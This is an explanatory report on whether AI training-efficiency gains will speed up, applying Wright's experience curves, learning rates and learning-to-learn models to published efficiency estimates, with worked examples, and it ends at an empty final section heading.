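# Will AI efficiency gains speed up before they slow? Experience curves and learning-to-learn effects

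## Experience curves, learning rates and what acceleration means

Each year, developers can train an AI model to a given level of performance with several times less computation than the year before. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI gave a best guess of about tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. A forecaster who wants to extend this record has to decide whether the rate will hold, fall as the easy improvements run out, or rise for some years before falling.

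The choice matters because yearly gains multiply. In an invented case where efficiency triples in the first year, holding that rate for four years makes efficiency 81 times higher. If the yearly gains shrink from 3 to 2.5, 2 and 1.5, it ends about 22 times higher. If they run 3, 4, 5 and then 3, it ends 180 times higher. Some forecasting tools exclude this last path by design. In Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model*, growth in algorithmic efficiency starts at a baseline rate and can only slow, falling towards zero as efficiency nears an assumed limit.

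Economists and engineers have studied a similar problem in factories since the 1930s. Their main tool is the experience curve, which relates unit cost or efficiency to accumulated experience.

### Wright's curve for aircraft labour

In 1936 T. P. Wright, director of engineering at the American aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, published an article on what determines the cost of airplanes. Mishina recounts in *Learning by New Experiences* that Wright plotted cost against each airplane's place in the production sequence. The line dropped steeply at first and then flattened. On logarithmic axes, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, it looked straight. Wright had little data, with fewer than 150 airplanes in one case and fewer than 40 in the other.

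According to *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses* (Colasuonno, 1967), Wright had begun these cost studies in 1922. According to *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* (Thompson, 2012), the idea that organisations learn had appeared in military procurement and scheduling at least a decade before the article, and Wright took care not to call his result a learning curve.

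The formula is

c = aX^(−b)

where c is the cost of a unit, X is the number of units made so far, a is the cost of the first unit and b is the learning exponent. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log c = log a − b log X, the equation of a straight line. The learning exponent is therefore the slope of the experience curve on log-log axes, with the minus sign left off. Each doubling of X multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), wherever on the curve the doubling starts. The percentage fall in unit cost with each doubling is the learning rate, and it equals 1 − 2^(−b).

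Aircraft makers came to expect what they called an 80% curve, in which the direct labour needed per airplane fell by 20% with each doubling of the number built. *Profit from the Learning Curve* (Hirschmann, 1964) gives the example that the fourth airplane took 80% of the labour of the second, the eighth took 80% of the fourth, and the hundredth took 80% of the fiftieth. The curve's exponent, b, satisfies 2^(−b) = 0.8, so b ≈ 0.322. If the first airplane takes 100 units of labour, the second takes 80, the fourth 64, the eighth about 51 and the tenth about 48. Each further 20% reduction takes more airplanes than the last, and a maker that has built 100 must build another 100 to achieve the next one. Solar panels are a present-day example. Clancy's *How useful are learning curves, really?* cites a fall of about 20% in their cost with every doubling of the number installed.

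"Learning rate" has several meanings in the literature, so a forecaster who copies a number should check what it measures. Hirschmann calls the 80% itself the rate of learning. Way, Lafond and colleagues (2017), in *Wright meets Markowitz*, call the 80% the progress ratio and use "learning rate" for the 20% fall, as this report does. Egelman, Epple and colleagues (2013), in *Learning by Doing in a Multi-Product Manufacturing Environment*, use "learning rate" for the exponent, which they write with its sign. Under these definitions, the same factory could have a learning rate of 80%, 20% or −0.322.

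The meaning of "cost" also varies. Colasuonno explains that Wright's formula described the average labour per airplane over all the airplanes built so far. J. R. Crawford, working with data from the Second World War, applied it to each airplane individually. If the first airplane costs 100, the second costs 80 on an 80% Crawford curve. On an 80% Wright curve, the first two cost 80 on average, so the second costs 60. After about the first ten airplanes, the two lines run nearly parallel on logarithmic axes and the difference matters less. From here on, c means the cost of the latest unit.

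Forecasters have no standard learning rate to apply to AI. Way and colleagues cite a survey in which the vast majority of learning rates lie between 5% and 40%, which corresponds to exponents from about 0.07 to 0.7. Minerals and fossil fuels mostly have exponents near zero. Wright's own figures differed by type of cost. *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (2019) notes that raw materials followed a 95% curve, far flatter than the one for airplane production. Hirschmann found that work that was three-quarters assembly tended to follow an 80% curve, while work that was three-quarters machining followed one of about 90%, and explained the difference by saying that people learn and machines do not. But the type of work does not fully explain learning rates, because the survey of more than 200 studies that Egelman and colleagues discuss found widely different rates within the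 same industry and for similar processes.

Experience is also harder to define than the formula suggests. Wright's list of causes included more proficient workers, fewer changes to disrupt them, better tooling, and the spreading of set-up time over more airplanes, which is an effect of quantity more than of skill. Hirschmann took a wider view. He counted technological progress as a kind of learning and included the specialists who look for improvements in the group that learns. An experience curve for AI makes little sense without this wider view, because nobody builds the same model a thousand times.

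Mishina's study of Boeing's Plant No. 2 in Seattle, which built the B-17 bomber during the Second World War, shows how hard it can be to tell what a fitted curve has captured. The five airplanes delivered in September 1941 took an average of 142,837 hours of direct labour each. By August 1944 the average was 15,316. The usual regression, over 40 months of data, gives a learning exponent of 0.472, or a learning rate of 27.9%. But monthly output also rose during that period, from 5 airplanes to a peak of 362. Because cumulative output is the sum of monthly output, the two rose together, and statistics alone can hardly separate the effect of experience from the effect of running a much bigger operation.

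### From unit cost to training efficiency

Efficiency, A, is the reciprocal of unit cost. If a unit costs 20% less, a fixed budget buys 25% more units, because 1/0.8 = 1.25. The experience curve for efficiency is therefore A = X^b/a, with the same exponent b as the cost curve.

AI has two such measures. Training efficiency is the inverse of the computation needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance. Training-cost efficiency is the inverse of the money needed, so it also reflects hardware prices and can rise in a year when nobody finds a better way to train a model. If the computation needed and the price of each unit of computation both halve, training efficiency doubles and training-cost efficiency quadruples.

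In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI measured efficiency by the amount of computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. They warned that training cost in dollars also depends on the hardware, how fully developers use it, and the cloud infrastructure around it.

Holding performance constant is the difficult part. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which probably took less computation to train than the company's GPT-4.5 yet does better on a range of benchmarks. We can tell from this that GPT-5 is more efficient, but not by how much, because the two models do not perform equally well. To measure the gain, someone has to find or estimate the computation that each method needs to reach the same performance.

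With an efficiency figure for each year, we can calculate the growth rate, which is the proportional gain in efficiency per unit of time, such as threefold a year. The learning rate is instead measured per doubling of experience.

### Three meanings of acceleration

"AI efficiency is accelerating" can mean that the absolute gain gets larger every year, that the growth rate is rising, or that the learning rate is rising. Each meaning leads to a different forecast.

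Larger absolute gains are the weakest of the three. Anything that grows by a constant multiple, such as an efficiency that doubles every year, produces them.

| Year | Efficiency | Gain during the year | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | – |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | twofold |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | twofold |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | twofold |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | twofold |

The yearly gain grows from 1 to 8 while the growth rate stays constant. The series therefore curves sharply upwards on an ordinary chart, though it is a straight line when the vertical axis is logarithmic. A forecaster who raises the growth rate because of the curve counts the compounding twice.

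A rising growth rate is a stronger claim, but it still need not involve any change in how well people learn. The reason lies in the experience curve. In logarithms, A = X^b/a reads log A = b log X − log a. The first-unit cost a does not change, so over any period the change in log A equals b times the change in log X. In other words:

growth rate of efficiency = learning exponent × growth rate of experience

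The equation is exact when both growth rates are logarithmic. In yearly multiples, if experience grows by a factor of k, efficiency grows by a factor of k^b.

Suppose the learning exponent is 0.5, a learning rate of about 29%, and experience grows fivefold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives roughly that growth rate for the training computation of the most compute-intensive models, though training computation may not be a good measure of experience. Efficiency then grows by a factor of 5^0.5, or 2.24, each year. If investment surges and experience grows tenfold a year, efficiency grows by a factor of 3.16 a year, so progress speeds up while the learning rate stays at 29%.

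A constant learning rate can also produce slowing gains. A factory on an 80% curve that makes the same number of units every year doubles its experience in the second year, but increases it by only half in the third and by a third in the fourth. Its efficiency grows by 25%, then 14%, then a little under 10%, and by the tenth year the gain is about 3%. The learning rate is 20% throughout, although an observer with only the yearly figures might conclude that the factory had run out of ideas.

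Likewise, the learning rate can rise while efficiency keeps growing at the same rate. If experience quadruples in one year and only doubles in the next, while the exponent rises from 0.3 to 0.6, efficiency grows by a factor of about 1.52 in both years, even though the learning rate has gone from 19% to 34%.

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) examined what the equation means for forecasting in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, using data on 51 products and technologies. If experience grows at a constant rate, an experience curve and a plain time trend fit the past equally well, a point they credit to Sahal (1979). In their data, cumulative production mostly follows a fairly smooth exponential path, which is why the two methods tend to forecast about equally well. The forecasts differ only when the growth rate of experience changes. In the example above, if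 experience doubled each year instead of growing fivefold, the time trend would still predict a gain of 2.24 times a year, while the experience curve would predict 1.41. A long, smooth record of past efficiency gains is therefore little help in choosing between the two forecasts if investment slows.

The time trend fixes the growth rate and the experience curve fixes the learning rate, whereas the learning-to-learn idea lets the speed of learning change. In *Learning to learn and productivity growth*, Sáenz-Royo and Salas-Fumás (2013) propose that people learn faster by building on what they have already learned. Productivity growth therefore rises at first, then falls as the process approaches its maximum efficiency.

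In a plant with steady output, experience grows by a smaller percentage each month, so an ordinary experience curve can only produce falling efficiency growth. Rising growth of this kind would therefore be a sign of more than an ordinary experience curve. AI developers, however, have been adding experience at a pace that keeps multiplying, and a faster pace alone could make efficiency growth rise.

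## Choosing how to measure AI efficiency and experience

An experience curve for AI requires one series for efficiency and another for experience. A factory can get both from its labour records and delivery counts. AI developers publish neither, so outside researchers have built their own efficiency series. Their central estimates of yearly efficiency growth range from less than twofold to sixtyfold. Some of that spread is noise, but much of it is due to researchers measuring different things.

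### What to hold fixed and what to count

The usual way to measure AI efficiency is to fix a level of performance, such as a score on a standard test, and find the least computation anyone had used to reach it by each date.

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI noted that a series of this kind can miss early gains, because better methods may already have cut a capability's cost from totally infeasible to merely high by the time it first appears. Test scores can also be unreliable, because developers can train a model to score well on a popular test without improving it much elsewhere. In the Epoch AI survey, Anson Ho treated this as a reason for only slightly more doubt about the fast estimates, since some of the improvement does carry over to other tasks.

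A forecaster could instead hold the size of the model fixed and measure how much its performance improves. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) mentions that Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a 1989 network for reading handwriting, keeping its size but updating the training methods, and cut its error rate by 60%. To convert that improvement into an efficiency multiple, a forecaster would need to know how much extra computation the old methods would have needed for the same result.

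Fixing the size does not fix the cost either. The computation needed to train a language model is roughly

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. If a developer keeps N the same and uses ten times as much text, training takes ten times the computation. Small models have improved partly for this reason, so a fixed-size series can rise when nobody has found a more efficient method.

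Holding computation fixed avoids that problem. Ho's survey compares GPT-3, from 2020, with OpenAI's much later gpt-oss-20b, which took about the same computation to train and does far better on a broad test of knowledge. Ho then used other GPT models to work out how much computation that much improvement normally takes. This gave an efficiency gain of two to five times a year, though the result depends on that conversion. For an experience curve, fixed performance is still the better choice because it gives the inverse of a cost directly.

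Counting computation instead of money keeps hardware prices out of the series but leaves out some real improvements. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of FlashAttention, which saves time and energy during training without changing the number of operations. A series measured in money would include that saving. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, instead measures how long it takes to train a small language model to a fixed loss on fixed hardware.

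Most series cover only the final training run. Hernandez and Brown warned that this can understate or overstate efficiency gains. Some new methods make training more forgiving, so developers waste fewer attempts, but the series don't count that saving. Other methods come out of long automated searches for a better design, and the compute used in those searches is also left out.

Researchers also have to choose whether to measure the efficiency of training or of inference (running the finished model). A developer pays for training once but for inference every time someone uses the model. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses inference because inference efficiency determines how much research a fixed stock of chips can do when AI systems are the researchers.

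Training efficiency and inference efficiency can move in opposite directions, because developers can trade one for the other. They can train a small model for longer than usual so that it needs less computation to run. Tadepalli cites a rough estimate that a tenfold saving in inference takes ten to a hundred times more training computation. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, make the opposite trade. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to such models was worth a tenfold increase in computation for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, but at a much higher cost per answer. A data series that tracks only training would show this as a tenfold efficiency gain, even though part of the gain comes from spending more on each answer.

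### How fast efficiency has grown

Hernandez and Brown made the best-known early measurement. Using public code, they retrained later networks until each matched the accuracy of AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set the standard in 2012. By 2019, matching AlexNet took 44 times less computation, which means the computation needed halved every 16 months and efficiency grew about 1.7-fold a year. They gave no confidence interval and stressed how few data points they had. They saw faster gains over shorter periods on other tasks, including a 61-fold reduction in three years for translation and an eightfold reduction in one year for playing Go.

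Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted an equation that predicts each model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from its size, training data and publication date. The equation multiplies size and training data by a factor that grows with the publication date, so the same number of parameters or amount of text counts for more each year. From that multiplier, they estimated that the computation needed to reach a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is equivalent to efficiency growing about 2.7-fold a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3.

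Their equation assumes a constant growth rate, so the fitted curve cannot show acceleration. To test for it, Ho and colleagues let the rate change once, trying break years from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster after the break in every case, but usually only marginally, and the difference was large only for 2017. They did not consider this strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, and noted that their test was too weak to rule out a smaller one.

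The equation also assumes that every developer has equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that this could badly bias the result, because the developers with the most computation may also have the best methods. In the survey, Ho accepted the criticism and said the true growth rate might be up to nine times lower.

Recent estimates are mostly higher. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher (2025) measured the capability of models from 2023 to 2025 with an index of benchmark scores and took their training computation from Epoch AI's estimates. For each level of capability, Scher drew a line through the models that reached it with less computation than any earlier model. The weighted average of the slopes was about 60-fold a year, and the median was 16-fold. Scher's overall judgement, which also draws on earlier work, was about 20-fold,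 with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. A similar check in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gave a median of about tenfold.

Trend lines fitted to so few points can be badly wrong. Ho's survey notes that one of Scher's capability levels gives an efficiency gain of 30,000-fold a year. It also compares Grok 4 and GPT-5, which were released about a month apart and performed similarly, though GPT-5 took about a fifth of the training computation. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5^12, or about 244 million-fold, in a year. The gap arose because xAI used a great deal of computation on Grok 4, not because methods had improved that much.

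Scher's word "catch-up" refers to how quickly the cost of reaching a level of capability falls once somebody has reached it. Followers know the level is attainable, and they may be able to copy the leader's methods or train on its outputs. Forecasters need this rate to estimate when a small company will match today's best model, but it is less useful for predicting what the leading companies will do next.

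*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measures the cost of inference by multiplying prices from April 2024 onwards by the number of tokens each model used on a test. Token counts matter because a reasoning model can be cheap per token and still expensive per answer. Among models that offered the best performance for their price, the cost of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. On a test of graduate-level science questions, it fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of scores but only 1.7-fold in the lowest.

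Much of the price drop came from cheaper hardware and stronger competition. To remove the effect of competition, they looked only at models whose weights anyone can download and run, reasoning that sellers cannot charge much more than cost for these. They then divided the price drop for these models by the fall in hardware prices. This left a drop of about threefold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms. For the science test, Tadepalli reports a figure of 3.2-fold, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 6.8.

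| Source | What it measures | Period | Growth per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Computation to match AlexNet | 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | none given |
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining computation for a fixed loss | 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 (95%) |
| Scher | Training computation for a fixed benchmark score | 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold; overall judgement 20-fold | 2 to 200 (80%) |
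| *The Price of Progress* | Inference price for a fixed score, less hardware and competition | 2024–2025 | about 3-fold | 1.5 to 6.8 (90%) |
| Tadepalli | Weighted average of four inference and training estimates | mixed | 2.5-fold | 1.5 to 7.5 (95%) |
| Epoch AI | Judgement covering all training computation | early 2026 | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80%) |

The training estimates rise from 1.7 to 2.7 and then to 10 or 20 from top to bottom, but the measure changes from row to row. Ho and colleagues counted only pretraining and judged models by how well they predict text. The estimates from Scher and the Epoch AI survey are also meant to include post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into a useful assistant, and are based on benchmark scores. Joining these figures into one series would create the acceleration a learning-to-learn model predicts just by changing the measure. Progress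 may well have sped up in recent years, and Ho's survey allows for it, but only a series that uses the same measure throughout can show it.

### When a bigger budget looks like a better method

Efficiency gains of tenfold a year are hard to reconcile with the changes developers have visibly made. Ho's survey compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. At tenfold a year, the later model's methods would be about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs are not very different. One possible explanation is scale-dependent improvement, in which a change in method yields a larger efficiency gain as the amount of training computation grows.

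Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested for this by training old and new designs side by side. The old design was the LSTM, the standard network for language before 2017. The new one was the Transformer, which replaced it and underlies today's language models. They trained each at a range of sizes, from under 2 million parameters to between 20 and 30 million, on the same web text. Then they plotted the lowest loss each design reached against the computation used. They subtracted the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable, and fitted a power law to what remained:

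- LSTM: remaining loss ∝ C^(−0.067)
- Transformer: remaining loss ∝ C^(−0.093)

The Transformer's loss falls faster than the LSTM's as computation grows, so its advantage widens. At about 10^15 operations, it needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM to reach the same loss. At a lower loss, which a Transformer reaches with roughly 3 × 10^16 operations, it needed 29 times less.

Given the exponents, an LSTM needs computation proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39, to match a Transformer trained with C operations. The Transformer's efficiency advantage is the ratio of the two, so it grows as C^0.39, or about 2.45 times for every tenfold increase in computation. An earlier version of the paper, which Ho's survey describes, gave gains of 6.3-fold and 26-fold at the same two points, corresponding to an exponent of about 0.42.

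Suppose that from now on nobody has a new idea, and developers only train larger Transformers, using four times as much computation each year. An analyst who compares each year's model with an LSTM will find that efficiency grows by a factor of 4^0.39, or about 1.7 a year (1.8 with the earlier figures). If computation instead grows tenfold each year, the measured factor rises to 2.45, and if it only doubles, the factor falls to 1.3. An analyst who saw the factor rise might attribute this to a learning-to-learn effect, even though the only change was faster growth in computation.

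This problem does not arise if performance really stays fixed. At a given level of loss, the switch to Transformers brings a single gain, which bigger budgets do not increase. The problem arises when researchers compare each year's largest models with an old method, or fit a single rate to models of very different sizes. In most statistical estimates, researchers assume that a method's gain is the same at every scale, and the studies that fit trend lines to record-setting models have too little data to check this assumption.

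Whether efficiency improves at all can depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large Transformers that all use a "mixture of experts", a design that activates only part of the model for each token. Efficiency in this series grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but does not grow relative to ordinary Transformers, because every model in the series has the same twofold advantage over an ordinary one.

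How much of the historical record this explains depends on a long extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, a typical training budget for a notable model in 2023. At that budget, they estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold since the LSTM, or about 2.1-fold a year since 2012. The switch to Transformers contributes a factor of 352, and dividing the budget better between model size and amount of text contributes a further factor of 3.7. Both changes matter more with larger training budgets, and together they make up 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. All the other improvements in the study together give 2.6-fold, or about 9% a year.

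The LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 operations, so the curve extends about five orders of magnitude beyond the data. The earlier version went as far as 10^23 operations, and the survey takes its gain of over 20,000-fold from that point. Small errors in the exponents can change the estimated gain greatly over such a range. When Gundlach and colleagues raised or lowered the difference between the exponents by 25%, keeping the curve fixed to the measured loss at 10^16 operations, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. They also concede that researchers have put less work into tuning LSTMs at large scale than into tuning Transformers, and a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap.

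Some outside evidence supports Gundlach and colleagues' curves over part of their range. At the computation budgets of 2017, the curves give the Transformer a 77-fold advantage. Hernandez and Brown found a 61-fold advantage over an older design in translation, and another estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite was 20- to 50-fold at about 10^19 operations. So the Transformer's advantage very probably grows with scale, at least up to that point. Its size at today's budgets is much less certain.

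### Better data and distillation

Developers also train on better text than they used to, and most efficiency series count this as better algorithms. Ho and colleagues said that their equation cannot separate the two. A model may need less text because it has a better way of learning or because the text is better.

Millidge (2025) argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that data accounts for most of the gain. Developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered and often synthetic text, aimed at the tasks they want models to do well. Millidge also saw signs that new architectures and training algorithms had begun to contribute more than they did from 2022 to 2024.

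In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) chose a published model design and a public collection of text to represent each period from 2019 to 2025. They trained the designs on different collections and scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 operations, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text was equivalent to using 12.0 times the computation, compared with 3.7 times for switching from the 2019 design to the 2025 design.

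The two gains multiply to about 44-fold. But when Patel and Han changed the design and the text together, efficiency grew 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar shortfall when they combined design changes. The gains they measured separately multiply to 21.7-fold, but the combination delivered 7.9-fold. Multiplying separately measured gains can therefore overstate the total by a factor of about three.

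Gundlach and colleagues give data a much smaller role. They estimate that it contributed at most a threefold gain, citing a study in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency. They consider this figure too uncertain to include in their total.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Patel and Han began in 2019 with GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so their comparison leaves out the largest change of design. They also worked at a small scale, where they expect careful filtering to matter most because a small model has little capacity to spare for poor text. Gundlach and colleagues measured loss on a single collection of text, so their method cannot detect the benefit of switching to a better collection. The Transformer may well be the biggest single source of efficiency since 2012, while better data is a strong candidate for the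 biggest since 2019. Ho's survey also reports that capabilities kept improving in 2025 without much growth in training computation, which better data, unlike scale-dependent improvement, can explain.

The distinction affects how long a forecaster should expect the gains to last. Patel and Han point out that most of the collections they used are selections from the same web archive, and choosing more carefully from a fixed stock can bring only limited gains. If data has driven recent progress, efficiency may be closer to its limit than the growth rate suggests, unless synthetic text can extend the supply. Data can also produce a burst of progress that has little to do with learning faster, since a company can buy a lot of expert-written material in a single year.

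Distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one, raises a different problem. DistilBERT, an early example that Ho's survey cites, kept 97% of the capabilities of the original model, BERT, and took 3% of the computation to train. On a fixed-performance series this appears as a gain of more than thirtyfold. But DistilBERT could not have existed without BERT. If BERT took 100 units of computation to train, DistilBERT took 3 more, so producing the first model of its kind took 103 units.

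Gains from distillation belong in a forecast of how cheaply followers can catch up, but they are misleading in a test of whether the field is learning faster, because they can appear whenever a leader releases a large model that others can copy. Excluding them is difficult because companies seldom disclose how they trained a model. Distillation probably does not fully explain the fast estimates, since some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found very rapid progress.

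### What to count as experience

An aircraft factory's experience curve plots the labour used per airplane against the total number of airplanes built, so the airplane is the unit of output on both axes. AI has no such unit, and each of the four main substitutes distorts the curve differently.

**Calendar time** is the simplest measure, and Ho and colleagues used it. It requires only publication dates. Lafond and colleagues found that it predicts progress about as well as an experience curve while experience grows steadily. However, it cannot account for a boom or slump in investment.

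**The number of models trained** most resembles a count of airplanes, but models vary far more than B-17s did. The language models that Ho and colleagues collected differ in training computation by more than eight orders of magnitude, and a simple count gives a student's test run the same weight as a very expensive model. The count also depends on what people choose to publish, and companies publish few of their experiments and hardly any of their failures.

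**Cumulative computation** gives large models more weight, and researchers can estimate it from public information. But it mostly reflects recent use. If the computation that developers use grows fivefold a year, the latest year makes up 80% of the total to date. Cumulative computation then measures little more than current scale. Mishina's study of the B-17 plant had the same problem, because experience and the size of the operation rose together.

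Scale-dependent improvement makes this worse. If efficiency grew 2.7-fold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, and cumulative computation grew fourfold a year over the same period, the learning exponent would be log 2.7 / log 4, or about 0.71, for a learning rate of 39%. If that estimate fully included the Transformer's growing advantage, 0.39 of the exponent would come from scale alone, and the remaining 0.32 would give a learning rate of 20%. The true rate could lie anywhere between 20% and 39%, and we can't determine it from the efficiency record alone.

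Learning rates based on computation are also not comparable with those from factories. Computation is an input, so adding it up is like counting a factory's total labour hours instead of the airplanes it has built. On an 80% curve, where b is 0.322, total labour grows roughly as X^(1−b), where X is the number of airplanes built, because each airplane takes less work than the one before. Efficiency grows as X^b, so it grows roughly as total labour raised to the power b/(1−b), which is 0.475. Measuring experience in labour hours instead of airplanes therefore raises the same factory's learning rate from 20% to 28%.

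**Cumulative research effort** is closest to the cause of progress, since researchers find most of the improvements. It also fits Hirschmann's wider view of a factory's experience, which included the specialists who look for better methods. The exponent that links efficiency to cumulative effort is called returns to research (r). However, effort is hard to count, and the possible measures grow at very different rates.

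Tadepalli collects several of them. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022. Research and engineering staff across the sector have grown by only about 23% a year. A combined measure that also counts computation for experiments grows about 3.2-fold a year. The table lists these beside training computation, and divides the logarithm of the same efficiency growth, Tadepalli's 2.5-fold a year, by the logarithm of each measure's growth.

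| Measure of experience | Growth per year | Learning exponent | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research staff across the sector | 1.23-fold | 4.4 | 95% |
| Staff at leading AI companies | 2.4-fold | 1.07 | 52% |
| Staff and experiment computation combined | 3.2-fold | 0.80 | 43% |
| Training computation of the largest models | 5-fold | 0.57 | 33% |

A single record of efficiency thus gives learning rates from 33% to 95%. These figures are rough, partly because the growth rates cover different periods. They also depend on the assumption that cumulative effort grows at the same rate as yearly effort. That is true only after many years of steady growth, but the hiring boom at AI companies is recent.

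The two staff figures differ partly because it is unclear whose experience should count. A company learns from its own work, but also by reading other companies' papers, hiring their staff and studying their released models. Counting only its own researchers leaves out what it learns from others, while counting the whole sector includes many people whose work has no effect on the best models. Both counts also leave out the research that AI systems now do, although Tadepalli assumes this was a small share of the total over the period.

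The choice of experience measure matters less for a forecaster who only wants to extend a steady trend. Sector staff grows slowly but has a large exponent, while computation grows fast and has a small one, so both measures give efficiency growth of 2.5-fold a year. The choice matters a great deal when testing for learning to learn, because the test is whether the exponent has changed. If companies double their hiring while their computation grows as before, and efficiency growth picks up, the exponent will rise when measured against computation but may stay flat, or even fall, when measured against staff. A rise that appears with only one measure of experience is therefore weak evidence of learning to learn.

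## Fitting a curve with a constant learning rate

Once a forecaster has chosen one data series for efficiency and one for experience, fitting an experience curve takes only a few lines of arithmetic. It takes more work to estimate how wrong the forecast could be and to check whether the learning rate was constant.

### From data to forecast

The traditional method is to take the logarithm of both series and run a regression, which finds the straight line with the smallest sum of squared errors. The slope of the line is the learning exponent. But a close fit is weak evidence that one series causes the other, because almost any two series that rise steadily for years will fit each other well.

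For this reason, Lafond and colleagues work with yearly changes. In terms of efficiency, their equation is

change in log A = b × change in log X + noise

A regression on levels treats a bad year as a temporary departure from the line. A regression on yearly changes treats the loss as permanent and forecasts from the latest observation. When Lafond and colleagues tried the regression on levels, about half of their technologies showed a standard warning sign of a spurious fit.

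Here is an invented example with five yearly changes.

| Year | Experience grows by a factor of | Efficiency grows by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 5 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 6 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 4 | 2.0 |

Let x be the natural logarithm of each factor for experience and y the natural logarithm of each factor for efficiency. The best-fitting exponent is

b = Σxy / Σx² = 6.08 / 10.85 = 0.56

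which is a learning rate of 32%.

The next step is to inspect the residuals, the gaps between the data and the fitted curve. The biggest is in year 3, when the curve gives 1.85-fold growth and actual growth was 1.7-fold. The pattern of the gaps matters as much as their size. On a log-log plot of efficiency against experience, points above the line at both ends and below it in the middle mean the exponent has been rising, and the reverse pattern means it has been falling. A long run of gaps on the same side suggests that errors carry over from one year to the next, in which case a simple error band will be too narrow.

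A forecaster should then fit the curve to only the earlier years and compare its forecasts with the later data. Repeating this from many starting dates is called hindcasting.

The last step is an error band. If σ² is the variance of the yearly noise, the variance of a forecast of log efficiency τ years ahead is

σ² × [τ + (sum of future x)² / (sum of past x²)]

The first term in the brackets grows because each future year adds a new shock. The second comes from error in the estimated exponent, which matters more in longer forecasts. In the example, σ is about 0.07. If experience grows fourfold a year for five more years, the curve gives a 49-fold efficiency gain, with a 95% range of about 26 to 90.

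A plain time trend fitted to the same five years gives a similar central forecast of 56-fold, but with a range of about 9-fold to 360-fold. The range is wider because the time trend treats every fast or slow year as noise, while the experience curve attributes most of that variation to uneven growth in experience. However, the experience curve's narrower range assumes that the forecaster knows how fast experience will grow.

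### Why a time trend usually fits just as well

Real experience data are rarely as uneven as the invented series. Sahal's result, that the two methods fit equally well when experience grows at a constant rate, follows from two equations. Suppose efficiency and experience both grow exponentially:

A = A₀e^(gt) and X = X₀e^(kt)

The second equation gives t = ln(X/X₀)/k. Substituting this into the first gives

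A = A₀(X/X₀)^(g/k)

This is an experience curve with exponent g/k, but the derivation doesn't require experience to cause progress. If a technology improved only with time, its record would still fit an experience curve perfectly as long as output grew exponentially.

Solar panels come close to this case. In Lafond and colleagues' 41 years of data, the logarithm of the price fell by 0.121 a year and the logarithm of experience rose by 0.318. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.38, the same as the exponent they estimated directly. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, made the same comparison for 62 technologies and found that the directly estimated exponents clustered tightly around the values from Sahal's formula.

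Experience, measured by cumulative production, tends to grow smoothly even when production is erratic, because each year's output is added to a large existing total. For primary magnesium, the standard deviation of yearly logarithmic growth was 0.63 for production but only 0.21 for cumulative production. Lafond and colleagues derived an approximate formula for the ratio of these two standard deviations. If production grows by g a year in logarithms, the standard deviation for cumulative production is √tanh(g/2) times the one for production. This ratio is about 16% when production grows by 5% a year, but 82% when it grows fivefold. Cumulative AI computation, which is mostly recent, should therefore reflect a boom or a slump far more clearly than cumulative production does in most industries.

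The two laws can be told apart only when the growth of experience changes, and Nagy and colleagues' database had too few such changes to distinguish them.

Such a change would still need careful interpretation, because causation can run the other way. When a product gets cheaper, people buy more of it, so a fall in cost can produce the growth in experience that supposedly explains it. Lafond and colleagues also cite research on fields where costs fell exponentially even though experience, measured by yearly patents, did not grow exponentially. The best test would be a change in experience whose cause was unrelated to efficiency, such as a sudden shortage of chips.

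### How accurate the forecasts have been

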